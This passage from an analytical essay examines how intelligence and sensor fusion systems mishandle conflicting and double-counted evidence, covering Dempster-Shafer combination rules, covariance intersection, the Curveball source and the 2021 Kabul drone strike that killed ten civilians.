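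R Project's page reports a related defence by Rolf Haenni, who argued in 2005 that the trouble came from how Zadeh modelled the situation. In the page's own version of the argument, Doctor A gave concussion no mass, perhaps because the doctor never considered it. The two doctors would then be working from different lists of illnesses, and the sensible way to combine their opinions is with "or". This puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" and almost nothing on a tumour alone. *DSmT* replies that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved.

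Which side is right depends on what the zero means, and a zero looks the same whether a source ruled something out or never considered it. An image classifier trained on twenty types of building gives no score to a twenty-first because it has no label for that type. If a fusion system treats the missing score as proof that the building is not that type, the modelling defence applies and the designers are at fault.

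Neither defence makes conflict visible, though. In the last column of the table, K falls from 0.9999 to 0.36 as the discount grows, although the doctors disagree just as much as before. Discounting turns part of their disagreement into "don't know", so K understates the disagreement when it is calculated after discounting. Discounting also requires someone to know how reliable each source is, and a clash between sources may be the first sign that one of them is unreliable.

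### Where other rules put the conflicting mass

Other researchers kept the multiplication step but changed what happens to the conflicting mass. Smarandache and Dezert, in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, define the main alternatives and add five of their own. The most elaborate of the five, PCR5, returns each conflicting product to the hypotheses that produced it, in proportion to the mass each contributed. Meningitis and concussion each contributed 0.99 to their product of 0.9801, so they split it evenly, while meningitis and the tumour split their product of 0.0099 by 99 to 1.

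| Rule | Where the conflicting mass goes | Result in Zadeh's example |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discarded, with the rest scaled up | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | The empty set, which can mean "none of the listed answers" | Empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Yager | "Don't know" | Don't know 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | "One or the other" for each conflicting pair | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
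| PCR5 | Back to the conflicting hypotheses, in proportion | Meningitis 0.4999, concussion 0.4999, tumour 0.0003 |

None of the four alternatives gives a tumour as the certain diagnosis. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* describes Dubois and Prade's answer as more informative than those of Smets and Yager. This is reasonable, since Dubois and Prade's answer shows which two diagnoses are in dispute.

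That advantage disappears when the question is only whether a building holds weapons. Suppose the informant's report assigns 0.9 to weapons and 0.1 to no weapons, and the imagery assigns the reverse. K is 0.82. Yager's rule moves all 0.82 to "don't know", and so does Dubois and Prade's, because "weapons or no weapons" is the same set as "don't know". The result makes two confident, contradictory sources look like two uninformative ones. PCR5 gives each answer 0.5, as it would if both sources had assigned 0.5 to each. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* notes that this kind of redistribution behaves much like averaging.

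Smets's rule keeps the conflict separate until a system needs a probability that someone can act on. The system must then divide by 1 minus the conflict, so *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* argues that the rule merely postpones the problem. Even before that step, a high "unknown" value is ambiguous. Mansell, who tested Smets's method in Horizon, suggested training sonar operators to recognise three possible causes: conflicting evidence, a vessel missing from the database, or a vessel disguising its signature.

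The results of Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule, and PCR5 can also depend on the order in which reports arrive, so two headquarters with the same three reports could end up with different scores. As Smarandache and Dezert explain, a system can avoid this by storing the products before any redistribution and combining each new report with those. This also preserves K.

*Design of a Framework to Facilitate Decisions Using Information Fusion* (Abo Neama, Ismail and colleagues, 2013) shows how redistribution fits into a larger decision system. The prototype used Arabic and foreign texts to work out which countries might be secretly mediating a regional dispute. In one step, 0.48 of the mass fell on pairs of countries that the model treated as incompatible. PCR5 redistributed that mass to the individual countries, leaving the pairs with zero. The system then converts the masses to probabilities,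 uses a Bayesian network to infer the motive for the most probable event, and shows the user a ranked list. The list does not show that almost half the mass had been in conflict.

### What a system would have to report beside the score

K is a poor measure of disagreement on its own. It is the obvious figure to display, since Dempster's rule calculates it anyway, and Haenni and Hartmann suggest using the mass on the empty set to measure overall conflict. But if two analysts both put 0.8 on weapons and 0.2 on no weapons, K is 0.32 even though they agree perfectly. With ten such analysts, it is 0.89. A warning that goes off above a fixed value of K would flag large groups of analysts who agree.

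Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, offer a basis for a better measure. They imagine a table of cases with one column for each source, and allow two sources to be combined only if their columns could be filled in without ever contradicting each other. This test is too strict for ordinary probabilities, because it would reject combining an analyst who says 80% with one who says 70%. Disagreement can instead be measured as the smallest share of cases in which the two columns must contradict each other. That share is zero for the two analysts who both say 80%, 10% for the pair at 80% and 70%, and 99% for Zadeh's doctors. A system could show it for each pair of sources, calculated before discounting.

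With a Bayesian formula, the system can list the evidence for and against separately and recalculate the score with each input removed. The two buildings then look quite different:

| | Undisputed building | Disputed building |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 86% | 86% |
| Combined ratio of the inputs in favour | 120 | 1,200 |
| Combined ratio of the inputs against | None | 0.1 |
| Score without the informant | 61% | 14% |
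| Score without the intercepted call | 51% | 17% |
| Score without the classifier | 56% | 98% |

These figures take very little computation. Horizon already displayed similar ones in the 1990s. Its results window showed how much evidence supported each statement, how much contradicted it and how much was uncommitted. Such totals show that sources conflict but not which ones, so each figure needs a link to the report behind it. The system also has to record whether a zero means "ruled out" or "not considered", and keep conflict separate from "don't know".

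All of this has to stay attached to the score when it moves to another system. If the first system passes on only the 86%, no later calculation can recover the fact that the classifier detected a bakery.

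## Counting one source more than once

A measure of conflict gives no warning when one source supplies several of the inputs, because copies of a claim always agree.

In the weapons-store example, this could happen in at least three ways. The informant might tell the story to a neighbour, who repeats it on an intercepted phone. Two agencies might each run the same informant under a different codename, so two reports arrive with different numbers, dates and wording. Or the informant's tip might determine where the camera is pointed and what the person reading the image expects to find.

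Duplicates can distort the Admiralty grades too. If an officer mistakes the second agency's report for independent confirmation, the claim gets a 1 for credibility as well as a second entry.

### Recalculating the weapons-store example

With three independent inputs, the ratios of 4, 6 and 5 raised the probability from 5% to 86%. If the intercepted caller was repeating the informant, the simplest correction is to count the two as one input and keep the stronger ratio, the intercept's 6. The combined ratio then falls from 120 to 30, the odds become 30 to 19, and the probability drops to about 61%.

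Keeping the 6 is generous. When two inputs may be related, the correct calculation is:

ratio for both = ratio for the informant's report × ratio for the call, given that the informant has already told the story

An independent caller has a factor of 6, which multiplied by the informant's 4 gives 24 for the pair. A caller who would repeat the story whether or not it was true has a factor of 1, so the pair's factor is still 4. A factor of 6 for the pair implies 1.5 for the caller, which might suit someone who knows the building slightly and would sometimes recognise a false story.

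The image may also be weaker evidence than it looks. A tip that only decides where the camera points does no harm if the image would be read the same way without it. But a tip tends to change an analyst's reading, and it can give even a classifier that doesn't use the tip more chances to find something. Suppose the classifier detects suspicious activity in 50% of images of weapons stores and 10% of images of ordinary buildings, so that a detection is 5 times as likely at a weapons store. Because of the tip, staff run it on six images from different days and report that it found something. If errors in the six images are unrelated, the classifier would find something in at least one image at 98% of weapons stores and 47% of ordinary buildings, a ratio of only about 2. If it found something in just one image and staff also reported that the other five showed nothing, the ratio would be about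 0.3, and the images would be evidence against a weapons store.

| How the inputs are related | Ratio for informant and call | Ratio for image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 24 | 5 | 86% |
| The caller repeats the informant | 6 | 5 | 61% |
| The caller repeats the informant, and the tip affects the image reading | 6 | 2 | 39% |
| The caller adds nothing at all | 4 | 5 | 51% |
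| The caller adds nothing at all, and the tip affects the image reading | 4 | 2 | 30% |

American analysts made a similar mistake with imagery before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Robb–Silberman commission's 2005 report on American intelligence failures, reports that imagery collection against suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. The added coverage included ammunition depots that satellites had not regularly photographed before. The analysts did not know how much the collection had grown and interpreted the additional images as a sign of increased activity.

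### Data incest in sensor networks

Engineers who build sensor networks call this fault data incest or rumour propagation. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as data circulating back to its sender. For example, one drone sends its estimate of a truck's position to a second drone, which combines that estimate with its own and sends the result back. If the first drone treats the reply as new evidence, it becomes more certain although nobody has looked at the truck again. A fusion system can receive its own output as input in the same way.

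The error comes from multiplying the estimates as if they were independent. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) prints that formula with the label "WRONG!" beside it. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) gives the correct rule for two sensors, which is to divide the product by the information the two estimates share. Suppose one headquarters combines the informant's 4 with the call's 6 and gets 24, while another combines the same informant's 4 with the classifier's 5 and gets 20. Multiplying 24 by 20 gives 480, or a probability of 96%. Dividing by the shared 4 gives the correct 120, or 86%.

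Dividing out the shared part requires knowing what it is. In an example from *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), the last of five nodes receives estimates from all four earlier nodes, and nodes 3 and 4 have already used the estimates from nodes 1 and 2. The last node can correct for this by adding the estimates from nodes 3 and 4 and subtracting those from nodes 1 and 2. Without the link from node 2, it can't make an exact correction. Similarly, a headquarters can't correct exactly for the overlap between two summaries of a report if it isn't allowed to see the report.

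The most direct remedy is to give every report an identity and keep it attached through every later step. Friedman, Rye and colleagues built a prototype for the US Air Force Research Laboratory that records these links in a graph (*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, 2020). In their fictional example, three sources place a cargo ship in the United States: its own transponder, a shipping news article and a Twitter post. A user can switch off any source or processing step and see whether the conclusion still holds. It holds without the transponder, but fails if the user also switches off the software that picks out names from text. The article and the post both went through that software, which a list of the three sources would not have shown.

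The prototype works only if every program and person logs each step completely, and Friedman and colleagues warn that gaps in the logs could make its results misleading. Report identities are also limited as a check, since two reports with different numbers can still come from the same person.

Mansell's sonar prototype relies on the operator to notice when two intelligence reports quote the same source. Mansell argues from the success of similar systems that people usually notice such links, or that the ones they miss matter little. This is plausible for a sonar team that knows its own sensors, but less convincing for reports from human sources, whose identities the agencies deliberately hide.

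### Covariance intersection

Tracking what two estimates have in common is often cumbersome or impossible, as Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues note in *Decentralized Data Fusion*. Covariance intersection is a way to combine estimates without knowing how their errors are related. It applies to numerical estimates, such as a vehicle's position, and uses their variances (average squared errors). Let a and b be two estimates of the same quantity, with variances A and B. If their errors are independent, the variance P of the combined estimate comes from:

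1/P = 1/A + 1/B

Covariance intersection instead uses a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

x = P × [ω × a/A + (1 − ω) × b/B]

Here x is the combined estimate, and the user normally picks the ω that makes P smallest. For a position in two or three dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives the simplest example, in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. Assuming independence gives a combined variance of 0.5, which would be unjustified if one estimate were a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1, so the second estimate adds no precision.

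When there is only one number to estimate, covariance intersection always keeps the better estimate and ignores the other. It is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 10 metres east–west and 20 metres north–south, and another is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an accuracy of about 13 metres in both directions, while assuming the estimates are independent would give about 9.

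The extra 4 metres come from not knowing whether the errors are related. *State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method as pessimistic because it treats all sources as totally correlated and so cannot benefit from any independent information they contain. But in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that no method of its kind gives a tighter safe bound for two estimates whose correlation is unknown, though this may not hold for three or more. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) extended the proof in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* to estimates that each cover only part of the unknown state. A better result requires some knowledge of which sources are independent, and Funk and colleagues use such knowledge to tighten the bound.

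The loss is much greater in the weapons-store example. *Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (2017) mentions a generalisation of covariance intersection that works for any probability distribution. For a yes-or-no question, it takes a weighted geometric average of the ratios instead of multiplying them. The average of 4, 6 and 5 can't exceed 6, which limits the probability to 24%. If the three inputs were independent, the evidence would justify 86%. It makes sense to use the rule only for inputs that may be related, and to try to find out which those are.

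Covariance intersection also can't detect a false report. The proof by Trumpf and colleagues assumes that both estimates are unbiased and that their stated errors are not too small. If a hundred reports repeat one person's lie, the method won't count them as a hundred confirmations, but the combined estimate will still be false.

### Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly assessed with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Both claims were false. *Case Study* recounts that the claim about mobile facilities rested almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, and that the claim about biological weapons rested largely on the one about mobile facilities.

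Germany's intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed the results to the DIA, but refused to let the Americans question him directly. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* describes a Senate report that said DIA officers translated the material back into English, causing some misunderstandings. The DIA sent almost 100 of his reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Its human intelligence service saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to judge his credibility.

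As the claim spread, its origin became harder to see. In December 2000, an American assessment attributed it to a single source and warned that the agencies could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. The October 2002 assessment attributed it to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides the original source, two people had supplied one report each, and a third was a known fabricator. The commission also found that frequent items in the President's Daily Brief gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source. Repetition can have a large effect even when each report is only weakly persuasive. If a reader initially gives a claim a 5% probability and treats each of 100 reports as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the probability rises to 87%.

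Analysts also thought they had real corroboration. The table lists the main items in *Case Study*, with one later finding about the contractors.

| Apparent support | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A second asylum seeker, in one report | The asylum seeker contradicted the report in October 2003, after the invasion |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, in one report | The DIA issued a fabrication notice in May 2002 but did not recall the report, and analysts used it again from July |
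| A fourth source, in one report | A foreign service refused to identify the person who supplied the information |
| Technical intelligence that confirmed buildings Curveball described | It showed at most that he knew the places, as a CIA officer argued at the time |
| The technical detail of his account | It came from Curveball |
| A "replication" of his design by American contractors | The contractors apparently produced only drawings |
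| Two trailers that troops found in Iraq in 2003 | Curveball himself said that parts in the photographs looked familiar, and the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen |

The finding about the drawings comes from the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg, whom Aftergood (2006) quotes in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible.

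Satellite images, which did not originate with Curveball, contradicted him by showing a wall across the path that he said the mobile trailers used. Analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them.

His claims also influenced the separate assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that the chemical team had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the two confident assessments would not have known that the chemical one depended partly on the biological one.

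Double counting was only part of the problem here. Investigators found no connection between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress, so at least one of the false corroborators seems to have lied independently. A perfect record of who said what would have shown how much depended on Curveball, but not that he was lying. The commission blamed the failure first on the agencies' strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons, which made one unvetted source seem sufficient. Accounts of what Curveball claimed also differ. German officials told the Los Angeles Times, for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. *Case Study* reports that he claimed to have been present at a production run when an accident killed 12 people.

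Still, the lack of source attribution affected people who could have intervened. In autumn 2002, a German representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal" because the chief assumed other reporting supported the same conclusion.

### Why protected identities hide common origins

Agencies conceal their sources for good reasons. A CIA email from early 2003 warned that if Curveball were exposed, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. But the details that could identify a source would also show whether two reports came from the same person.

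At the time of the commission's report, analysts usually could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one source or several. The CIA introduced fuller source descriptions in September 2004, which the commission considered a step in the right direction. The agencies also had no electronic record of which sources a finished assessment relied on. When the DIA issued a notice declaring the exile group's source a fabricator, analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the source's reporting, whose origin was not always obvious. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings held to check Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, but did not realise that some of the material came from that source.

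The problem is worse between countries. Foreign intelligence services often share a report without saying who supplied it, partly because they fear leaks. Several services can then unknowingly rely on the same person and appear to confirm one another. According to *Case Study*, extensive sharing of reports and even analysis was one reason Western services seemed unanimous about Iraq.

A permanent code number for each source would let analysts see when several reports came from the same source, without revealing a name. But anyone who stole the files could collect everything that one source had reported, and perhaps work out who had access to all of it. Code numbers also don't help when two agencies run the same informant under different numbers, unless both agencies let someone compare the real names.

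## The August 2021 Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was a 43-year-old engineer who had worked since 2006 for Nutrition and Education International (NEI), an American aid group. He was bringing water home to his family, but the military thought he was carrying a bomb for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State.

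The raw reporting in Kabul may have been largely accurate, unlike Curveball's reports, which were false from the start. The error was matching it to the wrong car. The people who made that match then interpreted eight hours of video on the assumption that it was correct.

Three days earlier, during the American evacuation, an ISIS-K suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the military expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led the command responsible for the strike, gave the most detailed official timeline of 29 August at a briefing three weeks later, and U.S. Central Command (2021) published the transcript. The New York Times reconstructed the day from NEI's security camera footage and interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues. Matthieu Aikins, one of the reporters, explained the findings in Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Drone Killed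 10 Afghans, Including Aid Worker & 7 Kids*.

### What the strike cell saw and what it inferred

The strike cell was the team that watched the drone video, compared it with incoming intelligence and carried out the attack. The table follows McKenzie's timeline, in local time.

| Time | What the cell saw or received | What it inferred | Did the inference depend on an earlier tip? |
|---|---|---|---|
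| Previous 36 hours | More than 60 threat reports, with repeated mentions of a white Toyota Corolla | ISIS-K would use such a car in its next attack | No, this was a tip |
| Previous 48 hours | Sensitive intelligence about a compound used by ISIS-K planners | A particular compound was the one to watch | No, this was a second tip |
| 8:52 am | A white Corolla arrived there, and a man handed its occupants a bag | This was the car in the reports | Yes, on both |
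| About 11:20 am | The men unloaded bags and jugs elsewhere, and a new report said an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | The new report was about this car | Yes |
| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Several men loaded the boot | The cargo was explosives | Yes |
| 4:51 pm | The car backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, and a man walked up to it | An attack was close, and the man was a co-conspirator | Yes |
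| 4:53 pm | The missile hit, and a large fireball followed | The car had contained explosives | Yes |

The Corolla tip could have fitted many cars. The Corolla is the most common car on Afghan roads, and anyone who has spent time in Kabul knows that it often appears in threat reports, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, an essay by a former government official. If one car in ten in the city were a white Corolla and twelve cars visited the compound in a day, there would be a 72% chance that at least one would match by coincidence. McKenzie did not say how many of the 60 reports mentioned a Corolla or how many separate sources they came from. He said most were based on intercepted signals and some on human sources, and that some of the intelligence conflicted.

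The compound mattered more because it was the reason the cell chose this Corolla over all the others. McKenzie called it the strongest lead, and as many as six Reaper drones watched it that morning. Official accounts disagree about whether it was the right place. While apologising for the strike, McKenzie said that the compound was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K and that rockets had been launched from it at the airport less than a day later, though later in the same briefing he said they came from "near" it. In November, according to Janes, the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, saw no reason to question the intelligence itself and thought the likely failure was in linking it to a specific house and car.

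If McKenzie was right, Ahmadi happened to visit a real ISIS-K site, and the visit was genuine but misleading evidence. The visit was not evidence of anything if Said was right, and the case against Ahmadi rested on little more than the kind of car he drove. The bag supports Said's version. According to the Just Security essay, the cell saw Ahmadi receive a laptop bag from his boss and thought this matched intelligence about how ISIS-K had carried out the airport bombing. If this was the bag in McKenzie's timeline, the man at the suspected compound was also an aid worker. The essay also cites later New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the real ISIS-K building was.

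The report that arrived at about 11:20 is the closest thing in the timeline to new, independent evidence. Nobody staged it to fit the car, and it came just as the men were unloading bags and jugs. But as McKenzie described it, the report mentioned a cell leader somewhere in Kabul but no car. By a rough calculation, the timing was also weak evidence. In McKenzie's timeline, the men picked up or dropped off a bag, a container or a passenger seven times in eight hours. If a report about supplies had arrived at a random moment that day, it would have had about a 30% chance of falling within 15 minutes of one of these events. Even if such a report were certain to match the real cell leader's movements, the match would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The classified version may contain details that made the report stronger evidence.

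The containers are the clearest example of a tip changing how people interpreted what they saw. NEI's security camera recorded Ahmadi and a co-worker filling empty plastic containers from a hose at 2:35 pm. Ahmadi's neighbourhood had a water shortage, and he regularly took water home from the office. According to NPR's *Reports* (2021), a guard told the New York Times that he had filled the containers himself and helped load them. The video from above could show men loading heavy-looking objects but not what was inside them, so the idea that they were explosives had to come from somewhere else. In McKenzie's own timeline, the men unloaded jugs at the same address that morning, so the cell probably watched the same jugs leave again in the afternoon.

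The cell did not know that the address was the office of NEI, an American charity, which also owned the car. Knowing whose office it was would have made it harder to see the yard as a bomb factory.

By the last stop, the cell was using one inference to support the next. Ahmadi had reached his own home at the end of an ordinary commute, but the cell grew more worried because the car was now closer to the airport than it had been all day. The man who walked up to the car appears to have been Ahmadi's cousin Naser, a 30-year-old former contractor for the US military. The only known reason to suspect him was that he approached Ahmadi.

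McKenzie said that the cell had cross-checked everything it saw against all the available intelligence, and he attributed the decision to the "cumulative force" of the day's evidence. But that intelligence included the tips that had made the car suspicious. The cell made many observations over eight hours of video, but these could not provide independent corroboration because the cell interpreted all of them in light of those tips.

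### The fireball

The explosion came too late to affect the decision to strike, but it strongly influenced what officials believed afterwards. Central Command said that day that "significant secondary explosions" showed the car had held a substantial amount of explosive material. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same argument and called the strike "righteous".

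The flames were larger than a Hellfire missile should produce, but the inference failed because explosives were only one possible cause. Central Command's first investigation could conclude only that either explosives or the car's own fuel tank had fed the fire. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank just behind the car, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

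Outside experts judged the evidence more accurately with less information. Three weapons specialists who looked at photographs and video for the New York Times pointed to a small crater, walls still standing, plants still in place and a second car that had not overturned. Two specialists consulted by the Washington Post thought that burning fuel vapour could explain any second explosion. The outside experts may have had an advantage because they had not spent the day expecting a car bomb.

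### Who else was in the courtyard

The strike cell was wrong about whether the car was a valid target and, separately, about whether civilians were close to it. It reported two adult men, one in the car and one outside. Ahmadi's brother told Aikins that the children of the house ran out every evening to meet the car and climbed in while it backed into the courtyard.

Said found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch but told reporters that this was "100% not obvious", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). He later told the New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds before the launch. The Just Security essay calls his view of this remarkably generous. It argues that after two decades of complaints about airstrikes killing children, the cell should have included somebody trained to look for them.

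Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the CIA sent an urgent warning about civilians, possibly including children inside the car, just after the launch and seconds before impact. The CIA's analysts were not sitting with the strike cell, and a communication breakdown apparently kept their information from reaching it in time. This kind of failure is especially hard to find later in the record of a decision, because lineage leaves out reports that never arrived.

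### The official findings

The military investigated the strike three times. Central Command's investigation led McKenzie to admit on 17 September that the strike had been a mistake. The defence secretary then ordered Said's review, which did not rely on the first. Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS [civilian casualties] in Afghanistan* (2021) gives the unclassified findings on a single page. A third evaluation followed in August 2022.

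Said concluded that the car, its driver and its contents had posed no risk to American forces. He blamed the strike on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

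The legal finding depended on what those people could reasonably have believed at the time. The military treated the attack as self-defence, which reportedly required "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, whereas many other American strikes required "near certainty". The strike cell's own commander, who had been part of the same effort all day, approved the strike.

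Said thought the cell's conclusion was wrong but "not unreasonable". He also said that the intelligence could have strengthened someone's belief that the car was a threat, but could equally have been read as benign. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If an aid worker is about as likely as a bomber to carry a bag or make a stop, seeing either has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the estimate. A whole day of such observations should also have barely changed it, but the cell became confident enough to fire.

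The review made three recommendations for strikes carried out under time pressure in cities:

- procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias
- better sharing of information among everyone involved in a mission
- a review of how strike cells check for civilians

Said proposed a "red team", a person in the cell whose job is to question each interpretation. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagines this person pointing out that an activity used to "reaffirm" that the cell had the right vehicle could be innocent.

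A red team would probably have helped in Kabul, where nobody seems to have asked what else the containers might hold. But a sceptic in the strike cell would also have heard the tip, which could influence how they saw the video. A stricter check would be to have a second analyst describe the video before learning why the cell was watching the car. If that analyst wrote "men loading jugs", the cell would know that it had added "explosives" itself. This would take time and a trained person, but the cell had eight hours and several drones.

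### Whether the failure went deeper

In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that nobody would face discipline. He acted on the recommendations of two generals. One of them, McKenzie, had three months earlier declared himself "fully responsible" for the strike. Lt. Gen. Said had left the question of discipline to commanders and had stressed that his silence on it did not rule out punishment.

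There is a reasonable case for the official position. The threat was real, and the people in the cell believed they were protecting a crowded airport. Said reported that everyone he asked to explain a decision gave a logical answer. It also became much easier to see that the jugs held water after someone found the security footage. Punishing individuals for misreading ambiguous video might mainly teach the next team to keep quiet about its doubts.

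Asking whether each person's answer was logical tests only one step at a time. It's sensible to interpret loading a car as loading explosives if the car is already known to belong to a bomber. The man in the courtyard is a plausible accomplice if the driver is a terrorist. Each inference can be reasonable given the one before it, even if they all rest on a weak match between a common car and a doubtful address. A high threat doesn't make a laptop bag better evidence, though it can justify acting on a lower probability because people may die during a delay.

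Critics outside the Pentagon wanted a much wider inquiry. The political scientist Micah Zenko, quoted in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), said investigators had made the same recommendations many times after similar incidents, and that the military never examines the intelligence behind them. Gnych and Purkiss (2021), writing for the monitoring group Airwars, called for a review of hundreds of other events in which American actions had probably killed civilians. Said advised against such comparisons because the time pressure in Kabul was unusual. McKenzie similarly said there had been no time to study the target's habits, although he also insisted that this "was not a rushed strike".

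Time pressure explains some of what went wrong, but several of the causes were years old. The military could have taken into account that Corollas are common, and put an American charity's office on a list of protected sites, before the emergency. In 2015, the Air Force failed to ensure that an aircrew had and used its no-strike list, and the crew attacked an aid group's hospital in Afghanistan, killing more than 40 people. Said's finding that no individual was negligent strengthens the critics' argument. If competent people followed their procedures and still killed a family, the procedures need more than a red team for one kind of strike. The published summary does not address who should have fixed them earlier.

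The critics also accuse the military of misleading the public. Central Command first said it had no indications of civilian casualties, but acknowledged later that day that it had heard reports of them. In response to a lawsuit, it gave the New York Times 66 partly redacted pages of its investigation in January 2023. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of the nine witnesses in those pages learned soon after the strike that civilians might have died, and that analysts concluded within three hours that three children had probably been killed. The military took 19 days to admit that the target was wrong. The Pentagon attributes its early statements to hurried reviews made in good faith. This is a believable explanation for the claim that Ahmadi worked for ISIS-K, which officials seem to have kept believing,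 but a poor one for the slow admission about the children.

### What the redactions leave out

JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) refers to page 222 of the Central Command document, so the military has released less than a third of it. Said's full report and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) are both classified.

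The public therefore cannot check the two most important links. It does not know whether the intelligence about the compound gave an address, a street or only a district, or who turned it into a point on the map. It also does not know how many sources mentioned a Corolla, or whether any report gave a number plate or a description of the driver that the cell could have checked against Ahmadi and his car. Said told reporters that there were other, classified correlations between Ahmadi's car and the ISIS-K one. These might make the cell's mistake easier to understand, but they concerned the wrong car, and according to Said, the military never tracked the right one.

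### What the case implies for machine fusion

People did most of the fusion in this case. Drones supplied the video and other equipment intercepted the signals, but the published accounts describe people comparing the two, and none mentions a model that scored the car. McKenzie said that over a day of watching "you begin to build probabilities", but there is no sign that anyone wrote one down. The case cannot show how often machine fusion fails or whether a model would have done better. It does mean that a similar mistake by a team using the Maven Smart System would not by itself prove that the software was at fault.

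A model that received the cell's conclusions would have repeated its error. Suppose the features were "visited a suspected compound", "loaded explosives" and "met an accomplice". All three would be recorded as "yes", and nothing would show that analysts had reached the second and third because of the first. An engineer who removed the compound feature to measure its influence might see the score drop only slightly, because the other two features would still reflect it. The tip about the compound would then seem unimportant, even though all three features depended on it.

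Person-detection software, run on the video without any information about the suspected bomb, might have detected the child two minutes before the launch. A database search could have identified the NEI office if someone had added it to the database. But no image classifier could have distinguished water from explosives inside a closed container. A classifier trained on earlier strikes would have learned from whatever results the military had recorded for them.

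The Kabul strike nearly became such a record. On 1 September, Milley still said that at least one of the dead was an ISIS facilitator. If the matter had ended there, the files would have shown a correct tip, a correct compound and a car full of explosives, and each source would have been credited with a success. Aikins could disprove that account because he reached the house the next morning. Reporters usually can't do that because most drone strikes happen in remote or dangerous places. Zenko estimated that the United States had carried out 350 to 400 similar strikes in Pakistan alone for which the public has no documentary evidence.

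## Earlier target designations and model outputs reused as evidence

If the military had never admitted its mistake in Kabul, the false record of the strike could have become evidence in later cases. An analyst watching another visitor to the suspected compound would have found the compound listed in the files as a proven ISIS-K site. Engineers training a model to recognise car bombs could have used the video of Ahmadi's Corolla as an example. Someone searching a database for how ISIS-K moves explosives might have found a summary that mentioned plastic jugs.

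The compound's entry would have been an inherited designation, a label that a new assessment takes from an earlier target list or database. A model can use such a label as a feature, for example "already on a target list". The video would have supplied a training label, the answer engineers give a model for a past case. Past nominations are tempting as training labels because militaries have thousands of them but few confirmed cases. The summary would have been a stored output, which is probably the hardest of the three to notice because it can have a date, an author and a reference number like any other report.

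People treated earlier conclusions as new evidence long before they had models, but a model can repeat the mistake across a whole city overnight. American analysts treated their conclusion about Iraq's biological weapons as evidence of chemical ones, and an old label may have contributed to the strike on a school in Minab in 2026.

An old designation may rest on good reports that the new analyst can't see, so ignoring every earlier conclusion would be a mistake. But an analyst who counts the designation in addition to those reports counts the same evidence twice.

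### From one informant to 85%

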